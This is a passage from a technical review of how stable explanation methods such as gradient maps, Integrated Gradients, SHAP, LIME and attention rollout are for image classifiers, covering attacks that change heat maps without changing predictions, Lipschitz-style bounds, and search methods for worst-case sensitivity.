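| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 388 | 58% |

Nobody could see a shift of half a grey level in either image. The larger image has 49 times as many inputs, and its scores change seven times as much.

This growth requires pixels to keep their usual range as images get larger. Scaling inputs to a fixed ℓ2 length, which Ghorbani and colleagues also mention, would shrink a grey level by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$ and cancel the growth.

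The first-order estimate is accurate only for small perturbations. In the larger image, the true change is a 66 per cent increase in one direction and a 47 per cent decrease in the other. For a radius of 8 grey levels, the estimate is 927 per cent, but the true change cannot exceed 138 per cent because the slope of the logistic function peaks at 0.25, which is 2.38 times its value at $w \cdot x = 2$. In a ReLU network, the estimate is too low because it is zero inside each linear region and leaves out the jumps in the gradient at the borders.

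The model also cannot explain why the pattern of a heat map changes, because all its scores change by the same factor. Ghorbani and colleagues divide each map by its sum in their experiments, which would remove this change completely. The pattern can change only if a model curves in some direction other than that of its gradient.

### How the map can change while the output stays put

The function $f(x) = x_1 + 10x_2^2$ has gradient $(1, 20x_2)$. At the point $(1, 0)$ the gradient is $(1, 0)$, so the map gives all the weight to the first feature. Someone who wants to change the output would move $x_1$, since a small change in $x_2$ has almost no effect on the output. But the gradient changes only with $x_2$, because the only non-zero entry of the Hessian is the 20 for $x_2$. Raising $x_2$ to 0.05 changes the output only from 1 to 1.025, but it changes the gradient to $(1, 1)$, which gives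 both features equal weight.

In the single-unit model, both attacks use the same perturbation, $r \cdot \mathrm{sign}(w)$, so changing the explanation also changes the prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues show analytically that once a network has two layers, the direction that most changes the explanation can differ from the one that most changes the prediction. They also measured the angle between these directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a network that they had retrained with softplus units, and describe them as orthogonal. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions are also nearly orthogonal, so the angle is little help in explaining either weakness. But because the directions are nearly orthogonal, an attacker can move far in the one that damages the explanation without moving much in the one that changes the label.

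Dombrowski and colleagues turn this picture into a theorem. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If a perturbation leaves the output exactly unchanged, it moves the input along this surface, and the direction of the gradient changes only if the surface bends. Let $n(x) = \nabla f(x) / \|\nabla f(x)\|$ be the gradient scaled to unit length. For two nearby inputs $p$ and $q$ on the same surface of a softplus network,

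$$\|n(p) - n(q)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}| \, d(p, q) \;\le\; \beta C \, d(p, q).$$

Here $d(p, q)$ is the length of the shortest path between the inputs along the surface, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the surface in the neighbourhood, $\beta$ is the sharpness of the softplus, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the network's weights. The theorem requires the part of the surface inside the neighbourhood to be connected and the gradient's length to stay above some positive minimum.

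Curvature here means how fast the unit gradient turns per unit of distance. In a unit direction $u$ along the surface, it equals $u^\top H u / \|\nabla f\|$ up to sign, which connects the theorem to the Hessian argument. This formula also explains the condition on the gradient's length, because dividing by a small $\|\nabla f\|$ where the model is nearly flat makes the curvature very large.

In the example, the surface through $(1, 0)$ is the curve $x_1 = 1 - 10x_2^2$, whose largest curvature is 20. Moving along it to $(0.975, 0.05)$ keeps the output at exactly 1 but turns the gradient by 45 degrees, which changes the unit gradient by 0.77. The path is 0.057 long, so the bound is $20 \times 0.057$, or 1.15.

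The second inequality comes from rounding the kinks. The second derivative of a softplus unit is at most $\beta/4$, so a smaller $\beta$ gives a flatter surface and a smaller bound. The bound grows without limit as $\beta$ does, so the theorem gives no guarantee for an unmodified ReLU network. It is also an upper bound, so high curvature allows a large change in the map but doesn't prove that one exists. A bound above 2 is uninformative, because two maps of unit length can't be more than 2 apart.

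The distance in the theorem runs along the surface, not straight through the space of images. If the surface is strongly folded, two images can be almost identical pixel by pixel but lie far apart along it. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that such images can have drastically different maps.

The theorem requires the gradient to be scaled to unit length. Mehrpanah and colleagues restate it for the unscaled gradient, using the graph of the function in place of the equal-output surface, but this version fails where the function is steep. For $f(x) = 5x^2$, the gradient rises from 10 to 11 between $x = 1$ and $x = 1.1$. The restated bound would allow a change of less than 0.02, because the graph is almost straight there, with a curvature of about 0.01 and a length of 1.05.

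### Why Integrated Gradients should move less

The same first-order calculation works for explainers built from the gradient. For gradient times input, the change in one score is

$$\Delta \Phi_i \approx \delta_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} + x_i \, (H\delta)_i.$$

For Integrated Gradients with baseline $b$, it is

$$\Delta \Phi_i \approx \delta_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x_\alpha)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha \;+\; (x_i - b_i) \int_0^1 \alpha \, (H_\alpha \delta)_i \, d\alpha, \qquad x_\alpha = b + \alpha(x - b),$$

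where $H_\alpha$ is the Hessian at the path point $x_\alpha$. The first term in each formula is the direct effect of changing the pixel's own value. The second term comes from curvature, and Integrated Gradients weakens it in two ways. The factor $\alpha$ appears because a perturbation of the input moves the points near the baseline very little. If the Hessian is constant and the baseline is zero, this factor alone halves the curvature term. In a deep network the Hessian also varies along the path, so contributions with opposite signs can cancel.

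Averaging also makes the jumps in ReLU networks smaller. In the earlier example of a single ReLU unit, crossing the kink raised gradient times input by 10.1 but Integrated Gradients by only 0.1, because 1 per cent of the path lay beyond the kink. In a network with many units, however, the attacker can look for a perturbation that shifts many of these crossings in a harmful direction at once, so averaging reduces the sensitivity but does not remove it.

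### The first attacks

Ghorbani and colleagues tested three explainers in 2017: the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. They used SqueezeNet, a compact convolutional network, and 512 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. They compared their 300-step searches with a baseline that moved each pixel up or down at random by the full radius.

At a radius of 8 grey levels, this random change alone reduced the average overlap between the top 1,000 pixels before and after to less than 30 per cent for all three explainers. The searches lowered both overlap and rank correlation much further. None of the perturbations changed a label or significantly changed the model's confidence. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to attack, as the calculation above suggests.

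A map can look similar even when overlap is low. The top 1,000 pixels are only about 2 per cent of a typical ImageNet input, and many pixels just below the cut-off may score almost the same as those just above it. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random-sign perturbations changed local patches but did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps. The shift in the map's centre of mass matched their visual impression better than overlap or rank correlation did. Integrated Gradients was the most robust explainer by this measure too, including in a smaller test on 100 images that added Deep Taylor Decomposition, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation.

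They repeated the attacks on CIFAR-10, where the maps proved more robust, and see this as support for the argument about high-dimensional inputs. The comparison is weak evidence because the network and the overlap measure also changed. Overlap was measured on the top 100 pixels instead of the top 1,000. Those 100 pixels are about 10 per cent of a 32 × 32 image, so even two unrelated maps would overlap more than on ImageNet.

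Two years later, Dombrowski and colleagues showed that an attacker can choose what the new map looks like. They attacked six explainers on VGG-16, a larger convolutional network, using 100 ImageNet images for each. Four were the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. The other two were guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as the gradient passes back through the ReLUs, and pattern attribution, which multiplies the network's weights by learned patterns before computing the gradient.

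Each run used two randomly chosen images. One supplied the target map, and a few thousand steps of gradient descent altered the other until its map matched. For all six explainers, the altered images' maps closely resembled their targets, every label stayed the same, and the outputs typically changed by only about 0.001. Dombrowski and colleagues report comparable results for ResNet-18, AlexNet, DenseNet-121 and CIFAR-10. In one demonstration, a photograph's map spells out "this explanation was manipulated".

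These results rule out a drop in the model's confidence as the cause of the changed maps. They also show that a relatively robust explainer can still be manipulated, since Integrated Gradients is among the six. Sarpong and Commey say such attacks can produce arbitrary maps. The experiments support this for a broad class of targets, mostly the maps of other photographs, but did not cover every possible target within a fixed radius.

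### An attack in one step, without access to the model

Both of these attacks need the model's weights to compute derivatives. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, introduce an attack that uses only predictions and explanations. It has four stages:

1. Classify the original image and note the class with the second-highest probability.
2. From a collection of images, pick the one that the model assigns to this second class with the highest confidence.
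3. Explain that image with the same explainer, and select a chosen share of the features that received positive scores.
4. Blend the values of these features into the original image, with a weight $\alpha$ for the new value and $1 - \alpha$ for the old one.

For a picture of a dog that the model might confuse with a cat, the attack adds a faint trace of the most cat-like features from another photograph. It blends them in a single step, with no search. With $\alpha = 0.03$, no value can change by more than 0.03 × 255, or 7.65 grey levels, so the result lies within the radius of 8 that Ghorbani and colleagues used. The highest weight that Pesce and colleagues tested, 0.15, allows changes of up to 38 levels.

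They attacked two networks trained on ImageNet. One was ResNet-18, and the other was ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Vision transformers split an image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to decide how much information each patch takes from the others. The explainers were the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over several baselines. Pesce and colleagues summed the absolute changes in all the scores and divided by the sum of the original absolute scores. The table gives some of their results for $\alpha = 0.03$, next to those for Gaussian noise:

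| Explainer | Network | 1% of features: attack | 1%: noise | 10% of features: attack | 10%: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | ResNet-18 | 24.9% | 22.2% | 48.9% | 40.1% |
| Plain gradient | ViT-B/16 | 22.3% | 8.8% | 49.8% | 23.6% |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | ResNet-18 | 11.5% | 15.1% | 37.6% | 35.4% |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | ViT-B/16 | 25.9% | 11.0% | 71.9% | 31.5% |

If the total score stays the same, a change of 50 per cent in this measure means that a quarter of the map, not half, has moved to other features, because the measure counts both the losses and the gains.

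On ViT-B/16, the attack changed the maps about twice as much as noise did. On ResNet-18 the attack's advantage was small, and with DeepLIFT SHAP and 1 per cent of the features, noise changed the maps more. The injected features also changed the images slightly more than the noise did, as measured by structural similarity, so part of the attack's advantage may come from a larger perturbation. At $\alpha = 0.03$ and 10 per cent of the features, the model's confidence in the original class changed by about one percentage point on average. At the strongest settings for ResNet-18 and DeepLIFT SHAP, it changed by almost 17 points, which makes it harder to argue that the explanation should have stayed the same.

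Pesce and colleagues conclude that the transformer's explanations are more vulnerable than ResNet-18's. For DeepLIFT SHAP, this holds throughout the table. For the plain gradient, the two networks differ little at $\alpha = 0.03$ and differ substantially only with heavier blending. At $\alpha = 0.15$ and 20 per cent of the features, the change is 119 per cent for ViT-B/16 and 82 per cent for ResNet-18.

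The attack gives only a weak lower bound on worst-case sensitivity, since it tries a few points and does not search for better ones. It matters in practice because someone who has a collection of images and can query a model and its explainer can use it to change the explanation without knowing anything about the network's internals.

### Searches and random noise on newer networks

Mehrpanah and colleagues compared six explainers on ResNet50 and on a ViT-B/16 with ReLU units. They trained both networks from scratch on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Their score is the distance between the two maps after scaling each to unit length, with a tiny penalty for changes in the output. A score of 0.10 corresponds to a turn of about 6 degrees and a score of 0.61 to about 36 degrees. They ran both an iterative search and a test with random perturbations, and averaged the scores over 500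 images. The following results are for networks without any special training for robustness:

| Explainer | ResNet50, search | ResNet50, random | ViT-B/16, search | ViT-B/16, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
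| Grad-CAM | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of a late layer by their average gradients and returns a coarse heat map. On ResNet50, it is the least sensitive of the six explainers under random perturbations but the second most sensitive under the search.

On ResNet50, the random score is higher than the searched score for gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. If both tests used the same ball, the search must have missed much of the possible damage, which is plausible because its ten short steps could cover only a tenth of the radius. The searched scores for these three explainers are therefore especially poor estimates of the maximum.

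Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, covered more ground with a simpler test. They computed max-sensitivity for 13 explainers on 8 pretrained networks with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, but drew only 3 random perturbations per image, so a search could raise their scores considerably. Here are the averages for the explainers based on gradients or attention, on three of the networks:

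| Explainer | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.77 | 2.69 | 1.24 |
| Gradient × input | 0.91 | 3.29 | 1.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.96 | 1.42 | 1.61 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| VarGrad | 0.61 | 16.41 | 73.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 1.94 | 0.20 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.19 | 17.18 | 0.21 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.09 | – |
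| AttnLRP | – | 0.93 | – |

Swin-B is a transformer in which patches exchange information only within local windows. GradientSHAP averages gradients over random baselines. VarGrad uses the variance of the noisy gradients, whereas SmoothGrad uses their mean. Grad-CAM++ refines Grad-CAM, and AttnLRP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to attention.

Results from one architecture do not carry over to another. Grad-CAM++ is the steadiest explainer on ResNet-50 and the least steady on ViT-B/16. Nishankar and colleagues warn that a few extreme images inflate some of the averages, particularly those of Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16 and VarGrad on Swin-B, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

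### Attention maps follow a different rule

Attention rollout has the lowest score in the ViT-B/16 column. It multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, accounting for skip connections, to estimate how much information from each patch reaches the output. Because it doesn't use gradients, the Hessian argument does not apply to it directly.

Mehrpanah and colleagues prove a different limit for such maps: the largest possible distance between two attention maps shrinks as the lowest entropy that the layer can reach rises. In a standard attention layer, the softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1, and their entropy is highest when they are all equal. If the entropy always stays close to that maximum, the weights are always nearly uniform and no two maps can be far apart. By contrast, a map that spreads its weight evenly over 196 patches and one that puts it all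 on a single patch are almost 1 apart in ℓ2 distance.

Their measurements on Imagenette fit this account. One way of training the network lowered the plain gradient's sensitivity from 0.11 to 0.07 but raised that of attention rollout from 0.12 to 0.35. The original attention was almost uniform, with an average entropy of 5.26 out of a maximum of 5.27, so rollout's low sensitivity went together with maps that barely distinguished between patches. The training lowered the average entropy to 5.03. Nishankar and colleagues report something similar on ViT-B/16, where attention rollout's highest-scoring point fell inside the box around the object in 64 per cent of images, against 61 per cent for a random point.

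However, the entropy of the unperturbed maps predicts sensitivity poorly. In a small transformer trained on CIFAR-10, the average entropy was less than 0.0001 below its maximum, yet the search changed the final layer's attention map by 0.91, a rotation of about 54 degrees. This is consistent with the proof, which concerns the lowest entropy the layer can reach under attack. An attention map can be spread evenly at the original input and concentrate on one patch at a nearby input.

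The search settings also differed between attention maps and gradient maps. Mehrpanah and colleagues took 50 steps of 0.05 for attention and 10 steps of 0.01 for gradients, so the attention search could move 25 times as far. Their scores therefore cannot be used to determine which kind of map has the higher worst-case sensitivity.

### Which orderings of explainers recur

Integrated Gradients was more stable than the plain gradient in every search considered here that compared the two. Ghorbani and colleagues found this on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and Mehrpanah and colleagues found it for all six combinations of dataset and network that they trained without special measures. In the latter study, scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.39 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.11 to 0.69 for the plain gradient. Together with the calculation of how averaging weakens the curvature term, these results make a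 fairly strong case that Integrated Gradients is more stable.

The random test of Nishankar and colleagues gives the opposite order on six of eight networks. Random perturbations cannot be the whole reason, because Integrated Gradients also had the lower random score on both networks in the table from Mehrpanah and colleagues. Normalisation may matter more. Nishankar and colleagues take absolute values and stretch every map to the range from 0 to 1, so the brightest pixel sets the scale for all the others. If the lowest score is zero and only the brightest pixel changes, losing a fifth of its score, every other pixel's normalised score rises by a quarter. This could most penalise explainers whose maps have a few extreme pixels.

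SmoothGrad scores lower than both the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients on all eight networks. Dombrowski and colleagues also found it substantially harder to manipulate than the plain gradient. A later section covers smoothing as a remedy.

Other rankings of explainers depend on the test. Gradient times input is less steady than the plain gradient on all eight networks tested by Nishankar and colleagues. In the searches of Mehrpanah and colleagues, gradient times input is five times steadier than the plain gradient on ResNet50, and the two are nearly tied in the other five settings. Ghorbani and colleagues found DeepLIFT easier to attack than Integrated Gradients, while Mehrpanah and colleagues report an equal or lower score for DeepLIFT in all six settings. Ghorbani and colleagues measured overlap, rank correlation and the centre of mass after long searches, while Mehrpanah and colleagues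 measured the angle between maps after very short ones.

Architectures do not rank consistently. For the plain gradient, the transformer has the lower searched score on Imagenette (0.11 against 0.61) and CIFAR-10 (0.29 against 0.35), but a much higher one on STL-10, a dataset with few labelled training images (0.69 against 0.27). In the study by Nishankar and colleagues, the pretrained ViT-B/16 is less steady than ResNet-50 for both the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients scores 0.89 on ResNet-50 in that study, 0.86 on MobileViT, which combines convolutions and attention, and 1.75 on EfficientViT-B2, which uses a simplified, linear form of attention. Training data and methods differ between these studies along with the architecture, so a score from one network is not a safe basis for choosing an explainer for another.

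## Perturbation-based explainers: bounds, measurements and obstacles

For the function $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + x_2$ at $x_2 = 1$, raising $x_1$ from −0.01 to 0.01 changes the plain gradient from (0, 1) to (1, 1), a change as large as the original map. Occlusion with a baseline of zero changes from (0, 1) to (0.01, 1), or by 1 per cent, because occlusion scores are differences between outputs and the output rises by only 0.01.

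A gradient map is stable only if the model's slope changes gradually. Occlusion requires only that the slope be bounded, which is true of every ReLU network. This suggests that perturbation-based explainers should be more stable than gradient-based ones, but in some measurements they are less stable.

Gradient times input gives the same two maps as occlusion here only because the kink lies at the baseline. In the earlier example, where the kink was at 10, gradient times input jumped by 10.1, whereas occlusion would change by only 0.1.

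### From the model's slope to a limit on the attribution

Lin and colleagues turn this reasoning into a theorem. They assume that the output differs between any two inputs by at most $L$ times the ℓ2 distance between them, and that its absolute value never exceeds $B$.

The analysis first bounds how fast $f(x_S)$, the output with only the features in $S$ present, can change. If the missing features take baseline values or values from the marginal distribution, the Lipschitz constant is still $L$, because the replacements do not depend on the input. Under conditional removal, the replacements depend on the remaining features, so a change in reported income also changes which values of a missing debt are plausible, and this shifts the output too. The constant becomes $L + 2BM$, where $M$ limits how fast the distribution of the missing features can change as the remaining ones change.

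For two Gaussian features with unit variance and correlation $\rho \ge 0$, their formula gives $M = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{2\rho/(1-\rho^2)}$. $M$ is 0 for independent features, 1.5 at $\rho = 0.9$ and 5.0 at $\rho = 0.99$. For a model that outputs probabilities, $B = 1$, so a correlation of 0.99 adds about 10 to the constant.

The next step concerns how the explainer combines the outputs. Let $v$ list the outputs for all $2^d$ sets of features. Occlusion, SHAP and RISE all compute $\Phi(x) = Av$ for some fixed matrix $A$. For occlusion, row $i$ contains a 1 for the complete set and a −1 for the set without feature $i$. If no output changes by more than $c$, no score changes by more than $2c$, and the whole attribution changes by at most $2c\sqrt{d}$. The same holds for SHAP, because the weights on sets that contain the feature sum to 1 and the others sum to −1. RISE only averages outputs with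 the feature visible, so its limit is half as large. Together, the two steps give

$$\|\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)\|_2 \;\le\; g\,h\,\|x' - x\|_2,$$

with $g = L$ for baseline and marginal removal and $g = L + 2BM$ for conditional removal. The factor $h$ is the first of the two norms of $A$ below:

| Explainer | Limit when no output changes by more than 1 | Spectral norm of $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | $2\sqrt{d}$ | $\sqrt{d+1}$ |
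| SHAP | $2\sqrt{d}$ | $\sqrt{2/d}$ |
| Banzhaf value | $2\sqrt{d}$ | $2/\sqrt{2^d}$ |
| RISE | $\sqrt{d}$ | $\sqrt{(d+1)/2^d}$ |

The Banzhaf value resembles the Shapley value but gives every set of other features the same weight. The spectral norm of $A$ is the largest factor by which $A$ can stretch a change in $v$, measured in ℓ2. Lin and colleagues do not use the spectral norm in their theorem, though it gives a much tighter bound for the Banzhaf value. Since $v$ has $2^d$ entries, it changes by at most $\sqrt{2^d}\,L\|x'-x\|_2$ in ℓ2 under baseline removal. Multiplying by the spectral norm gives a bound of $2L\|x'-x\|_2$, which does not depend on the number of features.

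In the opening example, $L$ is $\sqrt{2}$ and the input moves by 0.02, so the theorem allows the occlusion explanation to change by up to 0.08, but it changes by only 0.01. Another model could come close to the limit if its output rose at the original input and fell at every occluded copy.

The theorem does not cover LIME, whose matrix depends on the choice of weights, regularisation and intercept.

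### How much the bound says about a real network

If a 224 × 224 image is divided into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and the explained output is a probability, each occlusion or Shapley score lies between −1 and 1, so the attribution can never change by more than $2\sqrt{196} = 28$. The theorem improves on this bound only when $L$ times the length of the perturbation is below 1. If an adversarial attack can take the probability from almost 1 to almost 0 within the ball, that product is about 1 or more, and the theorem does not improve the bound. Such attacks succeed against most image classifiers without special training at a radius of 8 grey levels.

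Lin and colleagues tested the theorem on logistic regression with four Gaussian features, where they could compute its constants. They perturbed 50 test inputs in 50 random directions at each of 50 distances up to 2. No Shapley attribution changed by more than the bound. When they multiplied the model's coefficients by factors from 0.05 to 2, the largest changes per unit of distance grew in proportion. Conditional removal produced larger changes than the other two rules, as the theorem suggests.

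The bound was loose even here. With the coefficients that generated the labels (5, 0, 3 and 1), $L$ is 1.48 and the theorem allows a change of 11.8 at a distance of 2, but two attributions of a probability to four features can't be more than 4 apart. In the default setting, two of the features were identical, which makes the bound for conditional removal infinite.

They then trained neural networks on wine-quality data, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette with increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to lower $L$. On all four datasets, Shapley attributions changed less as the penalty grew. For Imagenette, the perturbations had ℓ2 lengths from 50 to 400, or very roughly 8 to 60 grey levels per value. All the perturbations were random, with 5 or 10 per input, so these experiments support the role of $L$ but don't measure the worst case.

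A global Lipschitz constant has to hold even at the function's steepest point. In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) therefore require the constant $L$ to hold only for a share $1 - \alpha$ of nearby pairs of inputs. They conclude that SHAP attributions then have the constant $2d^{1/p}L$, in the ℓp norm, for a share $1 - \beta$ of pairs. For $p = 2$ this is the same $2\sqrt{d}\,L$.

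However, $\beta$ can be larger than $\alpha$, because SHAP also runs the model on masked inputs. Khan and colleagues argue that $\beta$ approaches $\alpha$ when such inputs are very rare in the data, but smoothness on the data does not limit the model's slope at inputs the data hardly contain. Their guarantee also holds only with a certain probability over pairs of inputs, so it allows a few very damaging perturbations.

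### LIME as a smoothed gradient

For one version of LIME there is a more direct result. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, study C-LIME, which draws points $a$ from a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ around the input and fits a linear model to the outputs by least squares. It has no masks, bins, distance weights or limit on the number of features. They prove that its expected output is the same as SmoothGrad's:

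$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(a)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{cov}\big(a, f(a)\big).$$

The left side is SmoothGrad's average gradient, and the right side is the ordinary regression slope, covariance divided by variance. The two are equal by Stein's lemma, a standard identity for Gaussian variables.

In the opening example with $\sigma = 0.1$, both methods assign the first feature an attribution equal to the probability that a random point falls on the active side of the kink. This probability rises from 0.46 to 0.54 as $x_1$ moves from −0.01 to 0.01. The change of 0.08 is between the gradient's change of 1 and occlusion's change of 0.01.

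Agarwal and colleagues state in the 2021 paper that both expected maps have a Lipschitz constant of $G/(2\sigma)$ if the gradient is never longer than $G$. This constant is too low. For $f(x) = |x|$, $G$ is 1, and the averaged gradient at zero changes at a rate of $0.80/\sigma$. This function is the worst case, because the derivative of the averaged gradient in a unit direction $u$ is $\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x + \sigma\epsilon)\,(\epsilon \cdot u)]/\sigma$, where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise, and its length is at most $G\,\mathbb{E}|\epsilon \cdot u|/\sigma = 0.80\,G/\sigma$. Their main conclusion, that the limit is independent of the number of features, still holds.

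The result applies to the average over infinitely many samples, which C-LIME approaches more slowly than SmoothGrad. Each gradient that SmoothGrad averages contains $d$ numbers, whereas each model output that C-LIME uses is a single number, so C-LIME needs at least $d + 1$ outputs to fit $d$ slopes and an intercept. For a colour image with 150,528 values, that is at least 150,529 model calls. The published sample guarantee for C-LIME accordingly has an extra factor of $d$.

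In experiments on three datasets with 2 to 15 features, SmoothGrad and C-LIME agreed closely after about 100 samples. Stability was measured as the largest change in the explanation across ten sampled neighbours of each input. SmoothGrad's scores levelled off after about 200 samples, while C-LIME's took longer and settled at a higher value.

The guarantee for C-LIME also predicts that a very small $\sigma$ requires more samples, but in the experiments a smaller $\sigma$ needed fewer. The smoothness of the model can explain this. Near the input, a smooth function deviates from a straight line by an amount of order $\sigma^2$. Computing a slope divides this deviation by $\sigma$, so the error is of order $\sigma$ and shrinks as $\sigma$ does. The output of a random forest, an average of many decision trees, has jumps. At a jump, the deviation doesn't shrink with $\sigma$, so the error in the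 slope can grow as $1/\sigma$.

Common implementations of LIME differ from C-LIME in ways that matter for stability. They switch superpixels (groups of similar neighbouring pixels) on and off for images, and by default they sort continuous features into bins for tables. C-LIME's equivalence with SmoothGrad does not cover either version.

### Measurements that point both ways

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concluded in 2018 that perturbation-based explainers were more prone to instability than gradient-based ones. LIME did worst on handwritten digits. Adding a little Gaussian noise barely altered the predicted probability but drastically changed some LIME and occlusion maps. The search for the worst case used fewer evaluations for LIME and SHAP, which normally lowers the maximum instability found, so the smaller search cannot explain their poor results.

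Most of their tabular models were random forests. The theorem of Lin and colleagues does not apply to these, because a forest's output jumps at thresholds and no constant $L$ bounds its rate of change. For example, suppose a tree returns 0.2 for incomes below 50,000 and 0.8 above. With a baseline below the threshold, a rise in income from 49,999 to 50,001 lifts the occlusion score from 0 to 0.6.

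A year later, Yeh and colleagues got the opposite order for SHAP. These are their max-sensitivity scores without smoothing:

| Explainer | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.56 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 1.08 | 0.93 |
| Guided backpropagation × input | 0.58 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| SHAP | 0.35 | 0.93 | – |
| Square | 0.24 | 0.99 | 1.33 |

Square, the paper's own explainer, finds the attribution scores that best predict how the output changes when random square patches are removed. On CIFAR-10, SHAP's measured sensitivity is 19 per cent lower than that of gradient times input. SHAP and Square are the two steadiest explainers on the two datasets with small images, but on ImageNet Square is the least steady of the four tested. All the sensitivities are measured on random samples in the ball, so none of these gaps establishes how the true maxima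 rank.

The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement. The local Lipschitz estimate of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola divides the change in the explanation by the length of the perturbation, while max-sensitivity uses the change alone. Suppose two runs of LIME on the same image differ by 0.05 because they use different random masks. A perturbation of length 0.001 that has no effect would then give a max-sensitivity of only 0.05 but a ratio of about 50, so a search that maximises the ratio will favour tiny perturbations.

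### Separating random noise from sensitivity

A simple control is to run the explainer several times on the unchanged input. Let $\hat\Phi(x)$ be the result of one run, $\Phi(x)$ its average over all possible runs, and $V(x)$ the expected squared distance between the two. For independent runs,

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat\Phi(x') - \hat\Phi(x)\|_2^2 = \|\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)\|_2^2 + V(x) + V(x').$$

Two runs on the same input $x$ have an expected squared distance of $2V(x)$, so reruns at $x$ and at $x'$ are enough to estimate the noise and subtract it. Suppose the root-mean-square difference is 0.30 between repeated runs at either input, and 0.50 between runs on the original and the perturbed input. The input change then accounts for $\sqrt{0.50^2 - 0.30^2} = 0.40$. If runs on the two inputs also differed by 0.30, there would be no evidence of sensitivity to the input.

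A worst-case search keeps the largest of many noisy values, so the sensitivity it reports is probably too high, partly by chance. Re-evaluating the selected perturbation with fresh random masks removes this bias. Using the same masks for the original and perturbed inputs cancels much of the noise, but the result may then depend on those masks, so it still needs to be checked with new ones.

The same confusion can arise with text. Burger and Walter (2025) warn in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* that the design of one earlier experiment may have made LIME look less stable than it is, and they cite later work on the randomness of LIME's sampling.

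Reruns do not reveal every artefact of the explainer. If LIME sorts incomes into bins with a boundary at 50,000, then 49,990 and 50,010 fall into different bins. The explanation can jump between these two incomes even if the model is linear, and the jump will recur in every run. Superpixels cause a similar problem, because a change of a few grey levels can redraw their borders. All pixels in a superpixel share one score, so a pixel's attribution can drop from 0.6 to 0 when it moves from one superpixel to another.

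### Why projected gradient descent often fails, and what can replace it

These properties also make PGD harder to use. If the explainer draws new masks on every call, the gradient of the objective is partly noise. Bins and superpixel borders make the attribution jump at points that cannot be found from its derivatives. Random forests provide no useful derivatives, and neither do models that can only be queried over a network.

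For a neural network, one way out is to freeze the masks, the superpixels and the weights. The attribution is then $Av$ with a constant matrix, and the squared distance has the gradient

$$\nabla D(\delta) = 2 \sum_S \Big[ A^\top \big( \Phi(x+\delta) - \Phi(x) \big) \Big]_S \, \nabla_\delta f\big((x+\delta)_S\big),$$

where the sum runs over the masks. This works for occlusion, RISE and SHAP, and also for LIME if it keeps all features in its linear fit, and none of them requires a softplus copy. Occlusion with 196 patches uses 197 copies of the image. With 100 steps and three restarts, the search takes about 118,000 forward-pass equivalents, roughly half as many as the search of Myana and colleagues for Integrated Gradients. The final score should come from the explainer as people use it, with fresh masks and superpixels. The frozen search can't look for perturbations that redraw the superpixels,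 so it may miss the worst ones.

The gradient can also be estimated from queries, by making small random changes to the perturbation, recording how much the attribution moves, and fitting a linear model to the results. This applies C-LIME's method to the objective instead of the model. Each query now requires a complete explanation, so if an explanation takes 500 model calls, 100 steps with 100 queries each take 5 million calls. Even then, for a 32 × 32 colour image the estimated direction would have a cosine of only about 0.18 with the true gradient, because 100 random directions cover little of a space with 3,072 dimensions. No published worst-case test of LIME or SHAP seems to use this method.

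Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SAFARI*, use a genetic search, which requires no slope. It starts with 1,000 random images in the ball and repeats the following steps up to 500 times:

1. Explain every image and score it by how far its map differs from the original. An image with a changed label gets a negative score.
2. Choose parents at random, with higher-scoring images more likely to be picked.
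3. Swap a random half of the pixel values between the two parents in each pair.
4. Change some values at random, keeping the image inside the ball.

The genetic search was compared with random sampling, at 500,000 evaluations each and over 100 images per dataset. It found a max-sensitivity 2.4 times as high on MNIST, 8.5 times as high on CIFAR-10 and 17 times as high on CelebA, a set of face photographs.

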